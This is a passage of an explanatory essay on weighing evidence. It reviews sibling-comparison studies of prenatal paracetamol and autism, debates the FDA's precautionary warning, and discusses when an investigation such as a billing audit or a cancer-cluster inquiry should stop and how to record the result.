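In the Swedish study, the association disappeared when researchers compared siblings. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the sibling studies and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.03. If sibling comparisons are unbiased, a drug with no effect would be about 25 times as likely to produce that result as one that raises the odds of autism by 5%.

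*Prenatal Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) Use and the Risk of Autism* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared siblings in Hong Kong and found a hazard ratio (a ratio of the rates of diagnosis) of 1.00, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.11. This is strong evidence against a large effect, since the result is about 650 times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it raises the risk by 20%. But the result is only 1.6 times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it raises the risk by 5%. Headlines reported "no link", but the study was too small to provide much evidence about an effect as slight as the one in Sweden.

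The Hong Kong researchers also looked at paracetamol that women had taken before pregnancy. This should not harm a fetus conceived later, but in ordinary comparisons it too was associated with the children's diagnoses. Differences between mothers would explain that association.

#### Objections to the sibling studies

The Swedish records show only about 7.5% of women using paracetamol in pregnancy, while other studies find about 50%. If half the women took it, so did about 46% of those recorded as not taking it. A true 10% increase in risk would then look like about 5%. The missing records would also weaken the association in comparisons across families, so they can't fully explain why it disappears between siblings. But they probably weaken it more between siblings, because a mother tends to behave similarly in each pregnancy, so a recorded difference between her pregnancies is more likely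 to be an error.

Sibling comparisons also use only families in which one child was exposed and another wasn't, which leaves fewer cases. They can remove part of a real effect if the drug does harm through something that siblings share. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* (2026) sets out both objections, but notes that the Swedish analysis still had over 31,000 participants.

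In a Taiwanese study of 2 million births, the association disappeared when the researchers compared all the siblings together. But the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 when only the older sibling had been exposed and 0.74 when only the younger had been (epocrates, *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment*, 2026). The drug is very unlikely to cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones. According to the study's summary in JAMA Pediatrics, this difference reveals sources of bias and prevents firm conclusions from the sibling design.

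One simple explanation is that older siblings are more likely to have a diagnosis for reasons unconnected with the drug, such as more years of medical records. Suppose this multiplies their rate by r, and the drug multiplies a child's rate by e. The two hazard ratios are then r × e and e / r. Multiplying them cancels r and gives e² = 1.75 × 0.74, so e is about 1.14. The 95% interval for e runs from about 0.93 to 1.39, so even if this explanation is right, the Taiwanese result is compatible with no effect, a 5% increase or a much larger one.

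#### Whether the warning was justified

*Acetaminophen and pregnancy*, a September 2026 review, still argues that the drug's possible risks may be significant enough to warrant more research. Most of the year's other evidence and advice was reassuring. In June, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine published guidance that kept acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy (*New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*, The Highland County Press). An October review found little evidence that the drug causes autism or ADHD. The associations shrank when the reviewers focused on the best studies, though small associations remained in some analyses (Dolan, 2026, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*).

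The FDA's commissioner defended the warning by citing the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a possible harm without waiting for proof. But avoiding paracetamol has risks too. The FDA said that high fevers in pregnancy can endanger the child, and that aspirin and ibuprofen have well-documented harmful effects on the fetus.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that 2% of children would have autism anyway, and that there is a 10% chance that paracetamol raises that risk by 5%. Taking it would then add an expected one case per 10,000 pregnancies. That may be a reason not to treat a mild fever that needs no medicine, which is all the letter to doctors recommended, but it is a poor reason to leave a high fever untreated or switch to a drug with known risks. The evidence could justify more research and perhaps the letter, but not the president's advice.

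### Stopping without an answer

Some investigations should end before they reach an answer. The auditor should decide in advance how much to spend. She should stop when that money runs out, when no remaining check could change her decision, or when the remaining checks would probably give the same result whether or not H is true. For example, another ordinary comparison between mothers who took paracetamol and mothers who didn't would probably give the same result either way. Missouri's health department stops investigating a suspected cancer cluster early if the cases are too dissimilar, or too scattered in time or space, to share a cause.

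Suppose the auditor allows herself 24 of the supplier's invoices and finds three without a delivery record. She hasn't reached either of Wald's limits, but the results still have a likelihood ratio of 0.35. They lower the probability of false billing from 3% to about 1.1%. If she writes only "nothing found", a colleague may repeat the work next year, or may assume that she cleared the supplier. A useful record would look like this:

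| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The supplier bills for work it never did |
| Predictions, written beforehand | 30% of records missing if true, 5% if false |
| Invoices checked | 24, chosen at random, none from the batch that raised the suspicion |
| Result | 3 records missing |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.35, between the limits of 1/19 and 19 |
| Reason for stopping | Reached the planned maximum |
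| What would reopen the case | A complaint from the warehouse, or a missing record on the next invoice |

She should also note what the check could not have detected. If the supplier bills falsely on only one invoice in 50, her 24 invoices would probably include at most one false one, and she would learn almost nothing from the result.

Records of failed investigations also provide base rates for later ones. Several states in Goodman and colleagues' review rarely published reports on suspected cancer clusters, and New York had carried out many investigations without making them public. One health department that could not supply its reports said it had run over 300 investigations without finding a cause in any of them. If it had published those reports, residents who suspected a new cluster could have seen how similar suspicions had turned out.
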